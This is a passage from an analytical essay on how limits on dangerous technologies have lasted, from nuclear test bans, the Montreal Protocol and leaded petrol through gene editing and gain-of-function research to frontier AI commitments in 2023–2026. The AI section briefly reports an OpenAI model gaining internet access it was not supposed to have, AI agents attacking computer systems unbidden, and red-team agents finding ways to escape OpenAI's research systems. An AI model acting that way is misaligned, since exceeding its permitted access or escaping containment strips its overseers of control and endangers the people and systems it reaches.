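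These explanations are compatible, and one country's experience isn't enough to separate them. If the argument about timing is correct, the best time to limit a dangerous technology is before armies and industries depend on it, but this is also when people have the least evidence that it is dangerous.

### Nuclear tests

Limits on nuclear testing have held better than limits on the weapons themselves. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hoped to ban all tests. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for underground explosions. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected spying and would accept no more than three. The three countries settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. France and China did not sign and continued testing above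 ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996. It has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, from June 1998 to early 2026, only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion.

Restraint on nuclear testing may be weakening. In October 2025 Trump ordered American tests to resume, though his energy secretary said they would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 American officials accused China of having tested in secret.

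AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* suggests that the test bans helped stop nuclear weapons from becoming more powerful, and notes that the largest nuclear explosion took place in 1961. Military preferences probably mattered more, because as missiles became more accurate, armed forces could destroy the same targets with smaller warheads.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

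No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although nuclear powers have fought many wars and lost some of them. Fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, because the United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none. Many scholars think a taboo has developed that makes leaders unwilling even to consider using nuclear weapons.

Luck may also have contributed. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm.

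Like the space shuttle's runs of safe flights, the long record without nuclear use is only limited evidence of safety. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would have been 44%. At 2%, it would have been 19%. The yearly risk would have to exceed about 3.6% to make such a long record less than 5% likely. The record also has a bias that careful counting can't remove. If a nuclear war had killed nearly everyone, few people would be left to study the record, so those who do study it will tend to find that the worst has not happened.

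### What selected cases can show

Historians and campaigners made the ten cases in the table famous, and their reasons for doing so affect what the cases seem to teach. Suppose states tried to limit twenty weapons, and six of the limits lasted fifty years. If people remember all six successes but only half of the fourteen failures, the success rate will look like 46% (six of thirteen) instead of 30%. The bias could also make limits look less successful than they were, since writers who want to warn about a danger may prefer dramatic failures, and weapons that states quietly decided not to build get little attention.

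States also choose what to limit. When President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, his advisers thought they were of little added use to a country that had nuclear weapons. If governments mostly ban weapons they don't much want, the survival of these bans is weak evidence of how long a ban on something more useful would last.

Most of the limits are too young to show whether they can last for centuries. AI Impacts points out that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about fifty years. This is partly because so many began after the Second World War. A treaty that entered into force in 1975 is at most 51 years old in 2026, however well designed it is. The cases also aren't independent. The war in Ukraine damaged both New START and the landmine ban, so counting them as two separate failures overstates the evidence.

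Even a few cases can refute a sweeping claim. The INF Treaty shows that rivals can agree to give up modern weapons, and the Soviet biological programme shows that signing a treaty does not guarantee compliance. Comparisons that hold most things constant can show more. Besides the two rounds of missile talks, Coe and Vaynman compare two attempts to limit the superpowers' long-range nuclear forces. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but agreed on a similar limit in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space.

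Coe and Vaynman chose their three settings to cover different periods, weapons and countries. They note that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, and infer that the trade-off explains a substantial portion of all failures to control arms. But a share of spending doesn't show how often the trade-off prevented an agreement. To find that out, researchers would need a list of every time states considered a limit, including proposals that officials dropped before talks began.

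## Which limits on civilian technologies have lasted?

Limits on civilian technologies should be easier to keep than limits on weapons, because a company that breaks one gains money rather than a military advantage. Its rivals have less to fear from its cheating, and its own government has less reason to protect it. The best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam before scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation.

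Every country has ratified the treaty. According to the UN weather agency's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting chemicals above Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. If countries keep their current policies, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

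### Why the Montreal Protocol enforces itself

Protecting the ozone layer looks like a prisoner's dilemma among nearly 200 countries. A country that gives up CFCs pays the whole cost of doing so, but the whole world shares the benefit. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains how the Montreal Protocol changed these incentives.

Companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. Rich countries paid poorer countries' compliance costs, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. The treaty also banned members from trading CFCs, and products containing them, with countries that had not joined.

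A simple example shows how these measures work together. Suppose there are 100 identical countries. When one gives up CFCs, it loses 3 units of welfare, but every country, including itself, gains 0.1. If all of them give up CFCs, each ends up 7 better off, but a country that acts alone ends up 2.9 worse off. Now suppose the countries that give up CFCs trade only with each other, the rest do the same, and each trading partner adds 0.05 to a country's welfare. A country is then better off giving up CFCs once enough others have done so.

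| Cost of giving up CFCs | Other members needed before joining pays |
|---|---|
| 6 | Joining never pays |
| 3 | 79 |
| 1.5 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 54 |

Cheap substitutes and payments lower the number of members needed, and the trade ban then brings in the rest. Below that number, each country prefers to stay out, so the first members have to join more or less together. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. The first row shows a case where the trade ban fails. At a cost of 6, every country would still be 4 better off if all joined, but losing this much trade isn't a large enough penalty to make them join.

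Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was credible because members would benefit from carrying it out. If they had kept trading with outsiders, factories could have moved abroad and exported CFCs back to them, so members would have paid for the phase-out without getting much protection. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had no credible threat. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make a larger cut in the next period, but it could refuse any new limit that wasn't generous. Canada was 30% above its Kyoto target in 2005 and faced no real penalty.

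Kyoto's targets also covered only five years, whereas Montreal's cuts are permanent. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) describes compliance with Montreal as near-perfect and its sanctions as so credible that members never had to use them.

But because members never used the sanctions, it is also hard to tell how much the sanctions mattered. Nearly every country might have joined anyway if giving up CFCs was cheap enough. Barrett accepts that conditions were unusually favourable, because ozone loss harms every country, partly by causing deaths from skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals cost fairly little. The treaty required a cut of only about half until members agreed on a full phase-out in 1990. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that making that first cut would cost the United States about $21 billion and gain it over $1 trillion in the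 long run, even if no other country made the cut. If that was even roughly right, the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, was not in a prisoner's dilemma when it agreed to the original treaty.

The evidence that the payments mattered is somewhat better. China and India, which both expected to use far more refrigerators, stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until the other countries agreed on a fund in 1990, and joined within two years.

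### The CFC-11 emissions

The treaty's most serious known violation involved CFC-11, which is used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so emissions should have fallen as old foam and equipment leaked their remaining CFC-11. In May 2018, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues) reported that emissions had instead risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016.

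They had three kinds of evidence. The amount of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, but only about half as fast as before. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall together with those of industrial gases from eastern Asia. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could have accounted for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

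Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan were close enough to narrow down the source of the new CFC-11 emissions. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) estimates that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40–60% of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, because much of the world has no monitoring station nearby. Campaigners and the New York Times had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

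The emissions then fell quickly.

| | Global emissions per year | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 tonnes | 7,000 tonnes |
| Peak years | 69,000 tonnes (2014–2018) | About 15,000 tonnes (2014–2017) |
| 2019 | 52,000 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes |

The global figures differ slightly from those of Montzka and colleagues because researchers later corrected for atmospheric circulation. Axios' *UN report* (2023) describes a UN-backed assessment that found the ozone layer again on course to recover.

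People detected and repaired this lapse. Emissions began to rise in 2013, scientists published the evidence five years later, and the excess had largely gone within about another year. Most of the delay was in finding the violation, so more monitoring stations would probably shorten the next lapse more than tougher penalties would. The treaty's reports had shown nothing wrong, because governments can't report production they don't know about. Even when the Chinese authorities looked for illegal production, their inspections found far less than the measurements implied.

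The Chinese government had little reason to protect a few foam makers trying to save money. The Soviet biological weapons programme was a much harder problem, because the government itself was the violator. The CFC-11 repair was also incomplete, because foam made during those years may contain 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11, which will leak out over decades whatever anyone does now.

The treaty also has a weakness that involves no cheating. It exempts chemicals used as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that industrial emissions are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. This is an example of policy drift, though members can still tighten the exemption. They had adjusted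 and amended the treaty seven times by 1998, and have since extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) warns that the treaty's growing workload will require enough money and reliable monitoring.

### Why leaded petrol lasted a century

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925 while a government committee investigated.

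The committee examined about 250 drivers, garage workers and others, found no clear cases of lead poisoning from the petrol, and concluded in 1926 that there was no good reason for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause harm and recommended further research at public expense. Sales resumed, but the government never paid for the research. For the next four decades, companies that made or sold leaded petrol paid for most studies of its health effects. The best-known researcher they funded, Robert Kehoe, argued that some lead in the body was natural and harmless.

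Resuming sales of leaded petrol in 1926 may have been defensible on the evidence then available. The failure to do the research was worse, because it left critics to prove that the fuel was harmful without the means to do so. The harm is also easy to miss, because lead slightly lowers the intelligence of millions of children and raises adults' risk of heart disease, and no single victim can show that petrol was the cause. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people in industrial countries carried about a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors. He lost research funding after he challenged the industry.

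The change came partly by accident. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975 to reduce smog, and lead ruins the converters. Filling stations therefore had to sell unleaded petrol, and carmakers now had a reason to oppose lead too. The amount of lead in people's blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980 as sales of leaded petrol fell. The Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits in 1982 but tightened them instead, partly because of this evidence. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

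Poorer countries took longer because their cars were older and many of their refineries needed expensive changes to make good petrol without lead. The industry also kept looking for customers. In 2010 Innospec, a maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and admitted paying Indonesian officials to keep buying the product. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

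A return to leaded petrol for cars now seems very unlikely. It would wreck the catalytic converters in most of the world's cars, and refineries have already paid to switch away from lead. As with airline deregulation, companies' investments now help keep the reform in place. But for fifty years similar investments hindered the reform, because refineries and engines were designed around lead.

### The limits set at Asilomar

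In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and cause cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and no one is known to have openly refused. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

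They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Scientists could do low-risk experiments in ordinary laboratories, while riskier ones required sealed facilities and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments, such as those with genes from highly lethal microbes, would have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

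NIH began to relax the rules within three years. Researchers had found that the weakened laboratory bacteria survived poorly in the human gut. In other experiments, scientists gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and the bacteria caused either no infection or far less than the virus itself did. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

Loosening the rules was not a lapse, since the danger had proved smaller than people feared. Laboratories around the world have since done this kind of experiment for half a century without a known epidemic from it. The biologists who argued for looser rules did have their own reasons to want them. They wanted to do the experiments, and some had begun to found companies. Many also lobbied Congress against a stricter law. But NIH kept strict limits on some of the experiments that still looked dangerous, including those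 that put genes for the deadliest toxins into bacteria.

The case is less encouraging as a model for other technologies. The moratorium lasted only about seven months, few people knew how to do the work, and most of them depended on the same public funders. Scientists could also test much of the danger safely, which gave everyone a reason to wait for the results.

### Heritable gene editing

Editing an embryo's genes changes every cell of the child who develops from it, and the child can pass the changes on. After a gene-editing method called CRISPR made this much easier, the organisers of an international summit declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to make such children until the method was safe and society broadly agreed on its use. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to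 HIV, although doctors already had a simpler way to prevent infection from their father. A third edited child was born the next year.

Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, and in 2021 China made it a specific criminal offence to implant edited human embryos. A Russian biologist who had announced similar plans didn't get permission to carry them out. A 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it.

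The limit failed once and then became stronger. China had discouraged the practice since 2003, but its guidelines carried no serious penalty, and the scandal gave the government a reason to add one. In March 2019 a group of prominent scientists called for a global moratorium of perhaps five years, but governments never agreed to one.

In the United States, the restriction is a clause in the federal budget, first passed in 2015, that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with edited embryos. Congress has to renew the clause every year, so it can lapse even if nobody has the votes to repeal it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, and the full committee put it back a few weeks later.

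Commercial interest has grown since. In 2025 the company Preventive announced it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive's backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Another new company, Manhattan Genomics, said it wanted to prevent inherited diseases. Both said they would begin with research. In May 2025 three professional and industry organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, which suggests they no longer expected the existing norm to be enough.

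Weak demand has probably helped the limit last as much as law has. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can already have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few need gene editing. Demand could rise sharply if parents also expected editing to make their children taller or more intelligent, and a company could then look for a country without a ban.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

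In 2011 two research groups announced that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations might let the virus cause a human pandemic, but critics feared that an accident could start one. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for a year. In 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That October, the government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals.

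The pause initially affected about twenty projects, and officials exempted roughly half of them, some because they were needed to develop treatments. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and instead required a special review of proposals to create enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

It's unclear whether this was a lapse. The government had always described the pause as temporary, and a careful review could in principle protect people better than a pause with many exemptions. But nobody had shown that the danger was small, and a risk assessment commissioned during the pause concluded that a few kinds of experiment could significantly increase the risk of a pandemic. The agencies that funded the research decided which projects to refer for review, and over the next five years they referred only a handful. Neither the pause nor the review covered privately funded work.

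The Covid-19 pandemic made the subject much more political, because some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a policy that covered many more pathogens, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it did, President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and asked for a replacement policy within 120 days. The deadline passed that September without a replacement.

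In little more than ten years, American rules went from a pause to a narrow review, then to a broader review and back to a pause. Researchers complained each time that the definitions were unclear. Some also argue that overly broad rules make people less safe by delaying vaccines and the monitoring of new viruses. A president can easily introduce policy by executive order after an accident, but the next president can reverse it just as easily. The Biological Weapons Convention does little to limit these experiments, because it forbids making pathogens as weapons but allows research for peaceful purposes.

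### Technologies that people chose not to use

The cases so far are well known partly because people argued about them in public. The research group AI Impacts looked for valuable technologies that people had avoided or pursued slowly. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger.

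- **Geoengineering:** spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could reduce global warming. Korzekwa puts the benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion, but scientists and activists have blocked most experiments.
- **Nuclear power:** Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Human challenge trials:** deliberately infecting volunteers might have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner. Researchers did no such vaccine trial until after regulators had approved several vaccines.

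These cases can't show how common lasting restraint is, because AI Impacts chose them as examples of it. To estimate how often it happens, someone would need a list of tempting technologies drawn up without knowing which ones people had avoided. The restraint was also partial. Many countries kept building nuclear plants, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials for various diseases between 1970 and 2018.

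The case studies are more useful for showing what can make restraint last. Laws did much to limit nuclear power, but Korzekwa thinks they were effective because the public supported them, often after a frightening accident. In medicine, ethics boards enforce a norm that grew out of past abuses of research subjects, and a company that ignored the boards would lose its reputation as well as its approval. Regulators also have an incentive to be cautious, because people blame officials who approve something that goes badly wrong but seldom blame those who reject something useful. This incentive partly offsets concentrated industries' advantage in lobbying for weaker rules.

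Restraint can also reinforce itself by keeping a technology expensive. A technology usually gets cheaper as people build more of it, and nuclear power did so until about 1970. When opposition and regulation slowed construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply, and the higher costs discouraged further construction. By contrast, progress in civilian computing or chemistry can make a banned weapon cheaper to build even if nobody is building it.

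Korzekwa's main doubt about the cases is that the benefits may not have tempted anyone in particular. A vaccine that arrives a month earlier benefits society far more than the company that makes it. Geoengineering would help nearly everyone, but nobody has an obvious way to charge for it. What looks like restraint despite trillion-dollar benefits may therefore partly be weak demand among those able to act.

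Norms can also change quickly. Climate scientists largely avoided studying geoengineering until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published an article about it. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. A norm among climate scientists also does little to restrain investors who don't need their approval. In 2025 a start-up called Stardust raised $60 million to develop the technology, in the hope that governments would pay for it.

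A long-lasting limit isn't always a gain. Korzekwa thinks that avoiding nuclear power has led to thousands of deaths a year in some countries, mainly from coal plants' air pollution. In 2025, Belgium repealed its planned nuclear phase-out, loosening a limit that had probably made people less safe overall.

### What the lasting limits have in common

Limits on civilian technologies have mostly lasted where the people who could break them had another way to get nearly the same benefit. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, refineries could make petrol without lead, and most couples could have a healthy child without gene editing. Substitutes also make a limit easier to restore, because a government can enforce it without ruining an industry. Chinese foam makers, for example, could switch to other chemicals once enforcement made CFC-11 too risky to use.

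Leaded petrol doesn't fit this pattern well. Engineers knew in the 1920s that ethanol also prevented knocking, but anyone could make ethanol, while the lead additive was patented and very profitable. A substitute helps only if the most influential companies can profit from it or someone else is strong enough to overrule them. Challenge trials are an exception in the other direction. The norm against them held through a pandemic that killed millions of people, even though nothing else would have tested vaccines as quickly.

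Evidence about the danger mattered at least as much as substitutes. Measurements of ozone and of lead in blood gave governments a reason to tighten their rules, and experiments on laboratory bacteria gave NIH a reason to relax its own. In each case, both sides could eventually see who was right. Research on dangerous pathogens lacks comparable evidence. A laboratory could work safely for decades and still have a small chance each year of starting a pandemic, so its safety record can't show which side is right, and American policy has tended to change after accidents and elections.

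## How well have commitments to restrain frontier AI held?

The people who run the leading AI companies mostly agree that their technology could be extremely dangerous. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies and rivals have since made many promises of restraint, nearly all voluntary. The table lists the main ones, along with two government measures and two proposals that never became promises.

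| Date | Who | What they promised or proposed | Who could enforce it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Suggested limiting growth in frontier capability to "a certain rate per year" | Nobody yet | Nobody adopted it |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | To spend 20% of the computing power it had secured on controlling superintelligence | OpenAI | It disbanded the team in May 2024 |
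| July 2023 | Seven US companies, later 16 | To test systems before release and protect them from theft | Each company | Companies kept it unevenly |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | To pause training if its safeguards fell behind | Anthropic's board | Anthropic removed it in February 2026 |
| October 2023 | US government | Ordered developers of the most powerful systems to report their safety tests | Federal officials | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
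| May 2024 | 16 companies, in Seoul | Not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they couldn't keep below a set threshold | Each company | Many published safety policies, with thresholds they chose themselves |
| September 2025 | California | Required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | To give outside evaluators "employee-like access" | Each company | Evaluators have started work, reportedly with less access |
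| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | To pause training of its most capable models while it improved security | OpenAI | Training resumed on 1 October |
| 29 September 2026 | Six US companies | To adopt four layers of controls and audits | Each company | In place, without common tests |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | To delay its next large training run by "at least six weeks" | Anthropic | Due to last until January 2027 |
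| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI | Proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people | Not specified | Still a proposal |

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House's 2023 commitments, using what each had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% for protecting trained systems from theft. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so some probably did more than they disclosed, but commitments that outsiders can't check do little to reassure rivals.

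OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on superintelligence. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to that share. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had legal force, but it lasted less than 15 months. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, arguing that Biden's AI policies held back American innovation. Nobody had shown that the danger was smaller than Biden thought, so the revocation was a lapse, at least for the order's reporting requirements. In December 2025 Trump also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome.

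California can fine a company for breaking the safety framework it publishes under state law, but probably not for changing its other promises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate safety document to comply with the law and kept its better-known policy alongside it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the clearest promise to stop. It sorted AI systems into safety levels, modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Anthropic would test its systems as they improved. If one became dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards, such as better protection against theft or misuse, the company would have to introduce them before continuing. If it couldn't, it would pause training or delay release.

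Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and could change the policy with its board's approval. It loosened some terms before it dropped the pledge. From late 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insider theft that its third-level safeguards had to prevent, days before it first applied those safeguards.

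In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. It replaced the fixed trigger with published safety goals and regular reports on risk, and said it might still delay a dangerous system if it had a significant lead. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." A board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

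The metaphor refers to Ulysses, who knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast with ropes he couldn't undo. Competition was the most predictable reason for Anthropic to want to break its pledge, and it already had several rivals in 2023. A promise to pause that doesn't hold under competition protects people mainly when there is little pressure to break it.

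Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, told TIME that without fixed triggers, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The condition about having a lead may also not apply often, since Amodei himself wrote in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The best defence is that a pause by Anthropic alone might have made the world less safe. Less careful companies would have continued, and Anthropic would have lost its influence over them and its ability to study the most capable systems. In Gan's simulation of an AI race, a safety rule that bound only the leader raised the chance of catastrophe, which gives this argument some support. An unconditional promise to pause also gives rivals no reason to follow, because they benefit from it whatever they do.

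That would be a good argument for promising to pause if rivals did the same. In January 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said they would favour such a pause. But the new policy made restraint depend on Anthropic being ahead, so if a rival stopped first, Anthropic could use the time to overtake it.

Another defence is that early safety policies were always meant to change. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds problems. He suggested that critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and more about whether companies keep revising their policies and resolve the questions they have left open. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. His argument works well for revising a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing,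 but less well for removing the consequence of failing a test.

Removing the pledge was a lapse, since Anthropic did not say the danger had shrunk. It is less clear how much protection people lost, because Anthropic never announced a training pause under the policy and nobody can know whether it would have kept its word. Anthropic also showed some restraint after dropping the pledge. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

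### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

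The statement committed nobody to slow down, so signers gave up little. It may still have been useful, because whether rivals hold back can depend on what they expect each other to do. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing, saying that the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

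1. Each company gives outside evaluators about the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers would have learned little from more time studying that year's systems, which could not act coherently or deceive anyone very well. He now thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

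*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. But companies kept releasing new systems. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models in November, and the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that releases continued across the industry. These releases didn't break any promise, because Amodei had said that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress. But the commitment is hard to assess because nobody had specified what pace would be too fast.

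Evaluators would make such promises easier to check, but Mowshowitz writes that they have not received the full access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Arms inspectors face the same problem. Even full access may not be enough. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about many of its weaknesses before it failed, and they had legal powers that AI evaluators lack.

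### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after one of them gained internet access it was not supposed to have. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted training and internal use of the models on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found several ways out, and OpenAI fixed the flaws.

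Ending the pause wasn't a lapse if the reason for it no longer applied, and OpenAI seems to have used the time for the purpose it gave. But OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough, and the public didn't learn that training had resumed until 23 October, three weeks after it restarted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses during an earlier review. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

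This delay matters because slow detection undermines restraint. Although three weeks is short compared with a lead of several months, it is longer than OpenAI's 11-day pause, so a rival that had paused in response would have stayed paused longer than OpenAI did.

The pause also didn't change OpenAI's direction. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which the company published a day after the pause began, calls for international safety standards and says OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on making AI safe.

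### The White House accord

Trump opposed a slowdown, but on 29 September he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their systems for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

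According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, although both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

The auditors and board committees go further than the promises of 2023. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose an undemanding auditor, much as Boeing's own employees checked some of its designs for the government. The accord also sets no limit on how powerful the systems may become or how quickly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

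It could still lead to something stronger. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the document allows for turning them into law later.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) repeated that a full pause was "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down. Anthropic would start the main training of its next model in January instead of November, or later if its safety work had not progressed enough. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company was moving more than a hundred employees to safety and security work. Anthropic did not stop smaller experiments, which would make up for some of the lost time.

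Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market 11 days earlier, after raising $81 billion. Tech Trenches argues that the announcement was good publicity and that nobody outside the company can verify the delay, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. But the same post notes that Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. Lying in a prospectus risks serious legal trouble, so the delay is probably real, and Anthropic can't have come up with the idea after the listing.

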